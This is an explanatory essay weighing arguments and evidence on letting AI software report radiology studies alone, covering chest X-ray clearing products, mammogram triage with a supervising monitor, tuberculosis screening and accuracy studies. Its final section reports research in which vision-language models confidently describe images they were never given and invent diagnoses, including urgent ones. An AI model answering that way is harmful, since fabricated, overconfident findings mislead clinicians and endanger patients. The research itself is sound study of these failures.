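People often miss things because they are tired, distracted or didn't notice them. Software is more likely to fail on patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, or because it lacks context. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that these errors overlap only in part, so a radiologist and a program can together find more than either would alone. The gain depends on the size of the overlap:

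$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{radiologist misses}) \times P(\text{software misses} \mid \text{radiologist misses})$$

Suppose a radiologist and the software each miss 10 nodules in 100. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss only one. If the software misses half of the nodules that the radiologist misses, together they will miss five, and if both miss the same ten, the second reader adds nothing. A nodule behind the collarbone is hard for both to detect, so their errors are probably related. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists nonetheless treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, so they may count the same evidence twice when the two agree.

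Software sometimes finds what people missed. In a 2024 study led by Topff, commercial software detected unreported nodules and pneumothoraces on chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. It also produced a considerable number of discrepancies with the radiologists' reports, and the extra findings help patients only if someone resolves these discrepancies correctly. In the study by Khoobi and colleagues, readers' edits moved AI drafts, on balance, away from the experts' answer.

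The argument from complementary errors fails if the software already finds everything the radiologist would, or if radiologists reject its right answers as readily as its wrong ones. Two differently built programs might also complement each other as well as a radiologist and a program do, in which case the argument would support a second reader but not necessarily a human one. The benefit of adding a radiologist also shrinks gradually as the software improves. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist catches nine more nodules in every 100 when the software misses ten, but only 0.9 more when it misses one. At some point, the radiologist's false alarms could do more harm than finding the extra nodules does good.

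Another argument is that an AI program repeats its weaknesses at every hospital that uses it. A radiologist who tends to overlook nodules behind the collarbone affects only their own patients, and colleagues have different weaknesses. A program with the same tendency may miss no more nodules in total, but if a patient comes back a year later, it may well miss the same nodule again, whereas a different radiologist may see it. The misses may also fall repeatedly on the same groups. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a large study in which chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed disease in female and Black patients. Brady and colleagues repeat a 2019 warning from several radiology societies that widespread use of autonomous systems can increase the risk of "systemic errors with high consequence".

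Uniformity also has an advantage, because once a developer has fixed a fault, every hospital can have the correction, whereas hundreds of radiologists can't be updated that way. Brady and colleagues imagine a hospital whose program for detecting bleeding in the brain has started to perform badly. From the pooled results, the hospital might trace the problem to one CT scanner and a recent software upgrade. But this check usually depends on radiologists' reports, which stop when the software reads alone.

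The argument from shared blind spots fails if hospitals use programs with different weaknesses, or if monitoring finds each weakness before it has harmed many people. Greater accuracy doesn't refute it, because more hospitals will buy a model that is clearly the best on the market. Such a model has fewer blind spots, but each one will affect more patients.

Finally, Nash and colleagues argue that radiologists need to see normal studies regularly to stay calibrated, because they judge what is abnormal against their sense of what normal looks like. In the earlier invented example, 3% of 1,000 studies were abnormal. If the software cleared the 876 it labelled normal, the radiologist would read the other 124, of which 27 (22%) were abnormal. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists' thresholds for calling a study abnormal would shift, and that the larger share of difficult cases would tire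 them and lead to mistakes.

Trainees may lose more, because confidently recognising a normal image is a skill that some consider harder than spotting disease. Using AI as an assistant requires people with that skill. In its 2026 comments to the FDA, the ACR said that the main users of detection and triage software should be able to interpret images without it.

It isn't clear, though, that reading mostly normal studies maintains radiologists' skills. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that it may make them more likely to miss disease, because a reader who has decided that an image is normal may stop searching too early. Assistive software can also erode skills. When triage software moves a study to the top of the list, a trainee who opens it already knows that it probably contains an emergency and loses the chance to find it unprompted. Brady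 and colleagues are most concerned about radiologists who come to rely on a tool and then have to do the task themselves when it fails.

The argument from calibration fails if radiologists' thresholds stay steady, or if simple remedies work. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixing some normal studies back into the worklist, and having trainees report AI-cleared studies a second time. In the example, returning a tenth of the cleared studies would add about 88 readings and lower the share of abnormal studies from 22% to 13%. More accurate software would at first make the problem worse, since it could clear more normal studies and leave fewer for people to see. The problem would shrink if software also read the abnormal studies on its own, but a hospital that wanted to check samples of the software's work would still need someone able to tell when the software was wrong.

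## The case for letting AI report some studies alone

People who want AI to read some studies alone argue that a specialist's reading takes time, that it adds almost nothing to some studies, and that many patients wait weeks for it or never get it. The most cautious of them would let software clear only plainly normal studies, while some hospital managers would give it most first readings.

### Normal chest X-rays

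At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, a radiologist or trainee spent three to four minutes on each chest X-ray, and about half of the X-rays were normal, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. Pennic (2026), in *Sectra Acquires AI Radiology Startup Oxipit to Scale Autonomous Diagnostic Imaging*, calls it a "massive misallocation of clinical resources" to make highly paid specialists dictate normal reports for hours. Patients with abnormal X-rays also wait longer for their results, because their images are in the same queue.

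Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, designed its ChestLink software to take over some of this work. In April 2022 ChestLink became the first product to win European certification for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist. It has a CE mark, which allows a maker to sell a device in the EU, as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. The Swedish imaging company Sectra now owns the product, as AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports.

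Oxipit's *How a small team in Vilnius beat Silicon Valley* describes software designed to report only X-rays that would look normal to any radiologist, and to leave a study to a human at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality. If it selects these X-rays correctly, a radiologist checking them would have nothing to correct, which removes the main reason for the check. But the software has to select them before any radiologist has looked, so the case for letting it report alone depends on how accurately it does so.

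Hospitals can introduce ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs it on the hospital's old X-rays and reports, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate what share it could clear with high certainty. In the semi-autonomous stage, the software drafts normal reports and a radiologist reviews them. In the autonomous mode, it signs off normal studies itself and sends all others to the worklist, marking up to 75 kinds of finding. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends the autonomous mode for hospitals that already use the semi-autonomous one.

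Leiden tested the software on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could have reported 15% to 20% of them as normal, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, so at three to four minutes each, autonomous reporting would save roughly 170 to 310 hours of reading a year. If half of the X-rays are abnormal, about a dozen abnormal ones a year would be reported as normal. A fair test would compare that number with how many radiologists miss, or how many tired trainees miss on a night shift. Nash and colleagues propose that autonomous software should at least meet Britain's standards for human readers of chest X-rays.

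Leiden has not yet made these savings. According to Oxipit, Dutch law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate each result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. But Lithuania is subject to the same Act, and at least one clinic there appears to let ChestLink report alone.

That clinic is Šeškinės Poliklinika in Vilnius, a large public clinic that takes over 2,700 chest X-rays a month. ChestLink "autonomously reports up to 80% of routine, healthy chest X-rays" there, according to Oxipit's *Knowledge hub*. The 80% covers only healthy X-rays, so if half of the clinic's X-rays were healthy, ChestLink would report at most about 1,080 a month. Oxipit, which has an obvious interest in the result, mentions faster reporting and a lower workload in its summary but gives no count of missed disease.

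Another Lithuanian clinic, Kaunas City Polyclinic, uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Healthy people can go home soon after the X-ray. The clinic performs 110,000 chest examinations a year, including X-rays that ChestLink did not clear. Check-ups suit the software well because most people who have them are healthy.

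Elsewhere, hospitals have moved more slowly. Oxipit expected fully autonomous use of ChestLink to begin in early 2023, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*. In June 2025, the Norwegian health trust Vestre Viken was only starting a pilot in which radiologists still review ChestLink's normal reports. Its implementation leader told Oxipit (2025) that the trust aims to drop that review once it has documented the software's safety. A hospital in Cyprus also chose the semi-autonomous mode, according to Oxipit.

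### Screening mammograms

Breast screening offers a larger saving, because many European programmes use double reading and nearly all mammograms are normal. On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a Class IIb certification for software that can report some mammograms alone. Vara (2026) calls the product "autonomous triage", although it removes studies from the radiologists' queue instead of reordering them. The certification covers only organised screening, so a radiologist would still read the images of a woman who has found a lump.

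The AI model sorts the examinations, and a separate system called ATMON supervises it. Together they work as follows:

1. ATMON sets an operating point for each screening site. This is the threshold that determines how cautious the software is about calling an examination clearly normal. One threshold may not suit every site, because equipment, working methods and the women screened all differ.
2. The model sorts each examination. It reports the clearly normal ones as normal, and no radiologist reads them. At least one radiologist reads each of the others.
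3. ATMON watches for changes in the mammography equipment, faults in the system and shifts in daily performance signals. It also tracks how many cancers the site finds and how many women it calls back for more tests.
4. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women and two readers assess each mammogram, for a total of 2,000 readings. If the software cleared half of the women and two radiologists still read each remaining mammogram, the total would fall to 1,000. The phrase "at least one radiologist" also allows a single reader for the rest, which would cut the total to 500. Women whose mammograms did not look clearly normal would then also lose one of their two human readers, so a programme would need to test that change separately.

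Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take back control. The comparison works best for faults that show up quickly, such as a new machine that changes the images, but missed cancers take longer to notice. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 would expect to find about 120, but chance alone would typically shift that total by about 11. If the software caused the site to miss 12 more cancers in a year, the drop might look like chance. ATMON therefore depends heavily on its faster signals, and Vara's announcement gives no numbers for their limits.

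The certification allows Vara to sell the product in this mode, but each country's screening guidelines must still permit its use. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it "tomorrow", and its announcement contains no results from autonomous use in routine screening. Vara cites PRAIM, a large German study, as an important part of its evidence, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI as support for double reading. Vara has also not named the independent body that assessed the product. Still, the product has permission that no other breast AI had, and guideline writers now have an actual product to write rules for.

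### Where the alternative is a long wait or no reader

Both products do work that available radiologists could do. In many places where tuberculosis is common, few or no radiologists are available. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that tuberculosis screening programmes could use computer-aided detection "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 or over. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

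The software gives each chest X-ray a score for how likely tuberculosis is. The health programme chooses a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for further tests before any treatment. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary laboratory test, while a missed case means someone with tuberculosis goes home and may infect others. WHO also recommends the software for deciding which people who come to a clinic with symptoms need testing for tuberculosis. It calls this use "triage", though the word also has other meanings.

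WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes an expert panel's comparison of three programs with human readers. The panel did not know the programs' brand names. It set each program's specificity, at a threshold that caught 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, against that of people reading X-rays in the same studies. Results varied widely between places for both software and people, and the ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. Some members thought the comparison might underrate the software, since the readers in the studies may have been more skilled than the general practitioners who read chest X-rays in many clinics.

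Suppose 20 of 1,000 people screened have tuberculosis. Software with a sensitivity of 90% would find 18 of them and miss 2. Those 2 misses would count against the software if a skilled reader could have found all 20. But if nobody is available to read the X-rays, the software would find 18 people whom X-ray screening would otherwise have missed.

The recommendation covers only tuberculosis of the lungs on digital X-rays taken from the front or back, and only products that perform at least as well as those the panel reviewed. The software does not look for lung cancer or other chest disease, which WHO lists as a drawback. WHO also notes that missing such disease has different ethical consequences for people who sought care than for those who did not.

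WHO has since extended the list of products. In June 2025 it approved six after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), but still did not recommend the software for children under 15. It also kept the recommendation in a guideline on tuberculosis and other diseases (WHO, 2025).

Nash and colleagues put Britain's shortage of radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. A backlog of 330,000 X-rays is one result of the shortage. Elsewhere in Europe, about 19% of radiologists are due to retire within five years, according to a talk reported by Healthcare in Europe.

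Triage can't shrink a backlog like this, because it only changes the order in which radiologists read the studies. If 100 X-rays arrive each day and radiologists can read 90, the queue grows by 10 a day. If software reported 15 of the 100 alone, the queue would shrink by 5 a day. Oxipit claims that ChestLink can take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting, so this example uses the low end of its range.

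As a compromise, some Norwegian clinics send patients with suspected fractures home if a program called BoneView finds no bone injury, and a radiologist reads every study afterwards, according to Helse Bergen's *Arbeidsflyt for bruk av Boneview KI beslutningsstøtte for skjelettundersøkelser ved mobil røntgentjeneste*. Patients wait less, but radiologists save no time, as the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* found at Vestre Viken. This arrangement could help patients waiting in an emergency department, but it would not clear Britain's backlog.

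Britain could reduce its backlog and keep a human reader on every study by training more reporting radiographers. At the European radiology congress in 2026, Fergus Gleeson of Oxford University Hospitals said there is little evidence that radiologists read chest X-rays better than other well-trained people who do it for a living. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* reports that he was concerned about how such readers are trained and assessed. British law currently requires a human to sign each report, and the public seems to prefer that. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

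The access argument is therefore much stronger for tuberculosis screening in a district with no trained reader than for a British hospital. Even in Britain, a fair comparison has to count the harm of waiting. A radiologist may be more likely than software to spot a small tumour, but if the X-ray waits six weeks to be read, the diagnosis comes late.

### Katz's proposal for New York

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, made his remark about replacing "a great deal of radiologists" at a panel on 25 March 2026. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he suggested AI could read mammograms first, with radiologists checking any that it called abnormal. He expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening, and asked the other hospital chiefs whether they should push New York State to change its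 rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said it would be "a game-changer".

For mammograms, then, Katz was proposing a kind of normal-only autonomy. As reported, the proposal goes further than Vara's, because software would clear every mammogram it did not flag, including those that were only probably normal.

Semafor attributed to Katz the claim that AI is better than people at finding breast cancer, but in this account it came from another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the network's software is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Such a low error rate is less impressive when disease is rare. If 60 in 10,000 women have breast cancer, close to the rate that radiologists found in PRAIM, 3 missed cancers would be one in 20 of the total. That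 sensitivity of 95% could still be better than a radiologist's, but the figure also depends on how long the hospital followed the women to see who developed cancer.

Radiologists were furious, and Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. He added that hospitals would happily cut costs at patients' expense if the law let them. Taken literally, his prediction would also apply to the tuberculosis screening that WHO recommends. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, responded more mildly. It said that it welcomes technology that strengthens physicians' judgement without replacing it, and that it would ask Katz to explain.

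Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists* reports that radiology staff account for less than 1% of the county system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software, against a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. Brunner is right that this would not rescue the system's finances, but $92 million would still pay for a lot of care. The figure is also irrelevant to Katz's other argument, that more women could be screened.

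### Jha and Gefter on chest X-rays

In their debate at the RSNA meeting on 4 December 2025, Jha went further than Katz and argued that AI should report every chest X-ray, including abnormal ones. Hospitals take so many, he said, that the X-ray has stopped being a diagnostic test. In the RSNA's daily bulletin, Klenske gives Jha's example of feeding tubes, which doctors now routinely check with an X-ray. If the image only has to confirm that a tube is in the right place, reading it does not require a medical degree, and AI can do it.

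For portable X-rays, which radiographers usually take at the bedside, Jha wanted AI to report three things: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax. "That's all you need," Carey quotes him as saying. Radiologists would control the system's quality and spend more time on difficult cases.

Jha also asked what the point of AI is if a radiologist must still check every X-ray. In one trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, AI assistance cut the average reading time from about 189 seconds to 160, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. Letting AI report an X-ray alone would save a radiologist about 189 seconds instead of 29.

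Gefter called total autonomy "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He said AI could not yet reason about complex cases or understand their context, and he preferred to have radiologists and AI correct each other's mistakes. Autonomous AI would also need continuous, real-time drift detection, which he said did not exist. Nine months later, Vara announced ATMON's role in its certification, so at least one company now claims to have built something like this for mammograms.

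Jha's comparison with a blood count fits some chest X-rays better than others. It works for a patient in intensive care whose doctors already know the diagnosis and want to check a tube. But when a family doctor orders an X-ray for a smoker with a new cough, nobody yet knows what is wrong, and the three items on Jha's list would not include a tumour. Even bedside X-rays may be harder than he suggested. Audience members pointed out that AI would have to recognise an enormous range of tubes and devices, their correct positions and the ways they can break.

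The changing use of chest X-rays partly supports Jha. Annemiek Snoeckx, chair of radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, told the 2026 European congress that doctors once used the X-ray to make a diagnosis but will increasingly use it to choose which patients need a CT scan. A radiologist would then see more detailed images of anyone with a suspicious X-ray. But a patient whose X-ray the software wrongly labelled normal might never get the scan, so a miss could do more harm than before.

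In an informal poll by the RSNA's daily bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. Respondents were self-selected, and Gefter's position in the poll concerned "totally autonomous" interpretation. The result is therefore weak evidence about letting AI report only normal studies on its own, a task Gefter thinks AI does well. The debate audience guessed that wide-ranging autonomy might be 20 years away.

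Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, declined to pick a winner. She later called AI "a weak soloist", mainly because programs that write whole reports sometimes mention things that are not in the images or records they received. She expects developers to solve this very soon. When she compared four such programs, the rate of such statements ranged from 5% to 55%, so a hospital's choice of program could matter as much as its choice between Jha's approach and Gefter's.

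## How accurate AI is when it reads alone

Under normal-only autonomy, the software's safety depends on its sensitivity, while its specificity determines how much work it saves. A false alarm only sends a normal X-ray to a radiologist, who would have read it without the software. Most of the evidence on both measures comes from chest X-rays.

### Tests on chest X-rays

In January 2026 Yuriy Vasilev and colleagues in Moscow reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, they reported an overall sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%, and concluded that the software is ready for clinical use.

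The individual results differ too much for those figures to describe any one product. The table lists six of the studies as the review reports them. The Dutch figures come from the original paper, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays called normal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all X-rays cleared |
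|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ups, Moscow | 575,549 | 290 of 260,348 | 99.9% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 749 of 19,632 | 96.2% | 72.5% | 71.5% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 1,011 of 3,033 | 66.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 18 of 650 | 97.2% | 47.9% | 42.9% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 299 of 12,711 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 28.6% |
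| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 10 of 1,100 | 99.1% | 28.0% | 8.5% |
| Two hospitals, Netherlands (strict threshold) | 1,670 | 60 of 1,191 | 95% | 53% | 18.8% |

The software missed one in three of the abnormal Indian X-rays. Even so, 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal, because only 3 in 1,000 of the whole set were abnormal.

The Moscow result is the most impressive, and the review treats it as the benchmark. The software read X-rays as they arrived, cleared more than half of them and missed about one abnormal X-ray in 900. But Vasilev led both the review and the Moscow study. The counts also contain no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any reader. The reviewers rebuilt most studies' counts from published percentages, so rounding may explain the zero. The review gives radiologists' reports as the reference standard. If a radiologist and the software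 both overlook a tumour, a study that relies on the radiologist's report will count that X-ray as correctly cleared.

The review's estimate of how many X-rays software can clear is even less reliable. The reviewers call the 42.3% figure a weighted average, but it is the plain mean of 12 results (one study supplied two), so a test with 810 X-rays counts as much as one with over a million. For Denmark and the Netherlands, they used the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared, 28% and 53%, instead of the much smaller share of all X-rays. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. Only two studies tested the software on X-rays as they came in.

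The Danish study, which Plesner and colleagues published in 2023, is older and much smaller, but it compared the software with radiologists. The software recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3% of them in their original reports. Radiologists sometimes leave out findings on purpose, such as a rib fracture that healed years ago, so many of these omissions were probably harmless. The gap was smaller for serious findings. Schalekamp and colleagues cite Danish figures of 99.9% for the software and 93.5% for the reports.

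A US study led by Nabulsi found an even larger gap on one set of X-rays, with a sensitivity of 98% for the software and 48% for radiologists. But the radiologists' specificity was 96%, against 38% for the software. Part of the software's higher sensitivity came from a lower threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, so the gap doesn't show that the software reads better than a radiologist. A program that called every X-ray abnormal would have a sensitivity of 100%. A low threshold is a legitimate way to make software safe when it works alone only on the X-rays it calls normal, as long as it still clears enough of them to be worth buying.

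### What 99% sensitivity means for 10,000 patients

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds suited to autonomous reporting gave a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%. With a sensitivity of 99%, software reading 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal, would miss 40 of the abnormal ones.

| | Specificity 28% | Specificity 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 1,680 | 4,020 |
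| Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | 40 | 40 |
| X-rays left for radiologists | 8,280 | 5,940 |
| "Normal" reports that are wrong | 1 in 43 | about 1 in 100 |

Both columns have the same number of misses, but the benefit differs greatly. At the lower specificity, radiologists would still read 83% of the X-rays, and the hospital would accept 40 wrong reports to spare them from reading the other 17%.

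The results would be quite different in breast screening because cancer is rare. If the software performed as it did on chest X-rays and screened 10,000 women, 60 of whom had cancer, it would clear between 2,783 and 6,660 women without cancer and miss 0.6 cancers, or three for every 50,000 women screened. At most one "normal" report in about 4,600 would be wrong.

If the sensitivity were only 90%, the software would miss six cancers instead of 0.6, but at the higher specificity, 99.9% of its "normal" reports would still be right.

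It is also hard to prove that breast software has a sensitivity of 99%. Suppose a trial with 60 cancers finds that the software missed none. If it really misses 5% of cancers, the chance of such a perfect result is:

$$(1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 0.046$$

Software that misses one cancer in 20 would still find every cancer in about one in 22 trials of 10,000 women, so a flawless result in a trial of that size can't rule out such a miss rate. If the software's sensitivity were 99%, a trial would need about 1,000 cancers, or some 167,000 women, to record just ten misses. It would also need years of follow-up to find the cancers that nobody noticed at screening.

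### How serious the misses are

Missed abnormalities range in importance from a tumour to an old pacemaker, and Schalekamp and colleagues report unusually clearly which kind the software missed. Three chest radiologists independently classified 1,670 X-rays as normal or as showing clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent or critical findings. They had the original reports but not the software's results, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

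At its standard threshold, the software cleared 753 X-rays, including 81 with relevant findings and 28 with urgent ones. At a stricter threshold, it cleared only 314, including 45 with irrelevant findings, 11 with relevant ones and 4 with urgent ones. It cleared no critical cases at either threshold, but the study included only 19.

Of the four urgent misses at the strict threshold, one was clearly serious, a mass at the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. Another was a nodule that earlier scans had shown to be a harmless lymph node. The third was a possible trace of old tuberculosis, and the fourth was a small patch of suspected infection that no CT scan had confirmed. The researchers suspect that the software missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. The software looks for ten kinds of abnormality, and its maker did not design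 it to certify an X-ray as normal. The researchers also chose the strict threshold using the same X-rays they tested it on, so the software may do worse on new ones.

If the 40 misses in the earlier example resembled the Dutch ones, about 30 would be irrelevant, seven relevant and three urgent. If radiologists overlooked 27.7% of these 40 X-rays, as the Danish reports did of abnormal X-rays in general, they would miss 11 and catch 29. To do so, they would have to read all the X-rays that the software had cleared, between 59 and 140 for each abnormality caught. At 189 seconds per X-ray, the unassisted average in the trial that the RSNA described, finding each abnormality would take between three and seven hours. Most of the findings would not matter to the patient, but about one in 15 would be urgent.

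This estimate could be too high or too low. X-rays that software misreads may also be harder than average for people, so radiologists might catch fewer than 29. But software can miss an obvious abnormality because that abnormality is not on its list, and a radiologist would probably see it.

Vasilev and colleagues propose a check that needs no radiologist. Two separately developed programs would analyse each X-ray, and if they disagreed, the final decision would favour the patient. They calculate that the second program would reduce the savings from 43.7% of costs to 40.4%. They expect the check to eliminate all clinically significant errors, but it would do so only if the two programs never missed the same serious finding. The programs would probably miss some of the same findings, for the same reasons that radiologists and software do.

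### What counts as a normal X-ray

The Dutch results also show that the software's error rate depends on the definition of "normal", so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of three rates. At the strict threshold, the software cleared 314 X-rays. If any finding makes an X-ray abnormal, 60 of those decisions (19%) were wrong. The number falls to 15 (5%) if irrelevant findings such as a hardened aorta are acceptable, and to 4 (1.3%) if only urgent and critical findings count.

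The definition of "normal" also changes how much work AI could save. Under the strictest definition, 29% of the Dutch X-rays were normal, and including those with irrelevant findings raises the share to 49%. The 2023 Danish study used a similarly strict definition, which helps explain why the software could clear so few X-rays. In 2024, Plesner's group published a second study, on using AI to identify the looser category of "unremarkable" X-rays.

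A single definition of "normal", even one chosen by professional bodies, would not suit every patient. After chest surgery, for example, an X-ray may show changes that the surgeon expects. Nash and colleagues point out that the software would need to distinguish these from complications that require urgent treatment. An X-ray with only expected changes is reassuring, but a program that compares it with healthy chests would classify it as abnormal. The safest choice is to send all such X-rays to a radiologist, and hospitals with many surgical patients would then save less time.

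### The same software in different hospitals

Nabulsi's study measured how much one algorithm's performance shifted between two collections of X-rays. On the first, the algorithm's sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 38.4%. On the second, the figures were 95.0% and 70.8%. At these rates, it would clear 384 of every 1,000 normal X-rays in the first collection and 708 in the second. It would miss 25 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays in the first and 50 in the second.

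The second result looks better if a hospital considers only its savings, but the rate of missed disease had doubled. This pattern would be expected if the software generally gave the second collection lower suspicion scores. More X-rays, both with and without disease, would then fall below a fixed threshold. Different scanners, different image processing or milder disease could lower the scores. A different way of labelling the X-rays could also contribute to the pattern, in which case part of the shift would come from the reference standard and not the software. Radiologists' results changed less between the two collections, with sensitivity rising from 48% to 54% and specificity falling from 96% to 94%.

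Vara's system is meant to deal with this problem by setting a separate threshold for each screening site. To find that threshold, a hospital has to test the software on its own images, including enough abnormal ones to measure a small miss rate. Performance can also drift after the hospital sets the threshold.

AI sometimes performs about as well at one hospital as at another. Schalekamp and colleagues compared software's results at an academic hospital and a community hospital, using the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen normal X-ray as more normal than a randomly chosen abnormal one. This was 93% at one hospital and 91% at the other, a difference that could be due to chance. But both hospitals are in the same country, and one threshold may not suit both even if the software's overall ability is similar.

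The AI's accuracy can depend more on which patients are X-rayed than on where. In the Moscow review, the type of population explained most of the variation between studies, with an estimated sensitivity of 99.9% in the general population and 96.2% in hospitals. I would not rely on the general-population estimate. The three studies behind it had sensitivities of 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7%, so it is essentially the Moscow study's own result. The hospital estimate is more relevant to most of the debate. At that sensitivity, the software would miss 38 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays.

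Nash and colleagues also note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, which an overall average can hide. The Dutch researchers excluded children and all 297 bedside X-rays in their sample, reasoning that few bedside X-rays are normal and doctors mostly use them to monitor patients. Their results therefore provide no support for Jha's proposal that AI should report bedside X-rays alone.

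### General-purpose models

The software in these tests was built to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on all kinds of text and images, can also describe an X-ray and suggest a diagnosis, and they have improved quickly. In September 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues tested them on difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The best model got about 30% right, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, overtaking radiology trainees at 45%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

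The same Indian laboratory has since given 16 models a new set of 200 cases. On accuracy alone, the best came close to radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also counted confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

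That gap matters for Gefter's proposal that AI should report its high-confidence findings and pass the rest to a radiologist, which works only if those findings are usually right. Several models made many mistakes with high confidence, and would have scored much better if they had more often declined to answer. Newer models have come out since this test, so the gap may already be smaller.

A good score doesn't prove that a model used the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) asked models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing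 medical images, 200 times for each type of image. It often invented a disease, including conditions that need immediate treatment.

On six widely used sets of test questions, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this without images because many answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions and patterns in the collection.

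*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for the invented images. The training data includes no questions with missing images, so a model doesn't learn how to handle them. It responds as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so the invented image often shows disease. A model that ignores images can also do almost as well in training as one that uses them, and more data of the same kind won't widen that difference. The paper's remedy is to train models to decline when the image does not support an answer.

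It is harder for a hospital to find out whether a model uses an image than to check that the image has arrived. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer, for example replacing an X-ray that showed fluid around the lung with one that did not. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. One model answered yes whatever the image showed, and another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four systems did use the image, but on about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly, they kept the same answer after the swap had made it wrong.

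That is a serious problem for a program that reports alone, because its answers may be right for typical patients but wrong for unusual ones. Hospitals can run a simple test for it before they buy, by swapping the images and checking whether the reports change.

Even when models use the image, they make odd mistakes. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

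The test used everyday pictures, and the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how often a model will misread an X-ray. But a radiology department needs the same answer each time it submits the same X-ray, and tests that allow one try per image don't measure that consistency.

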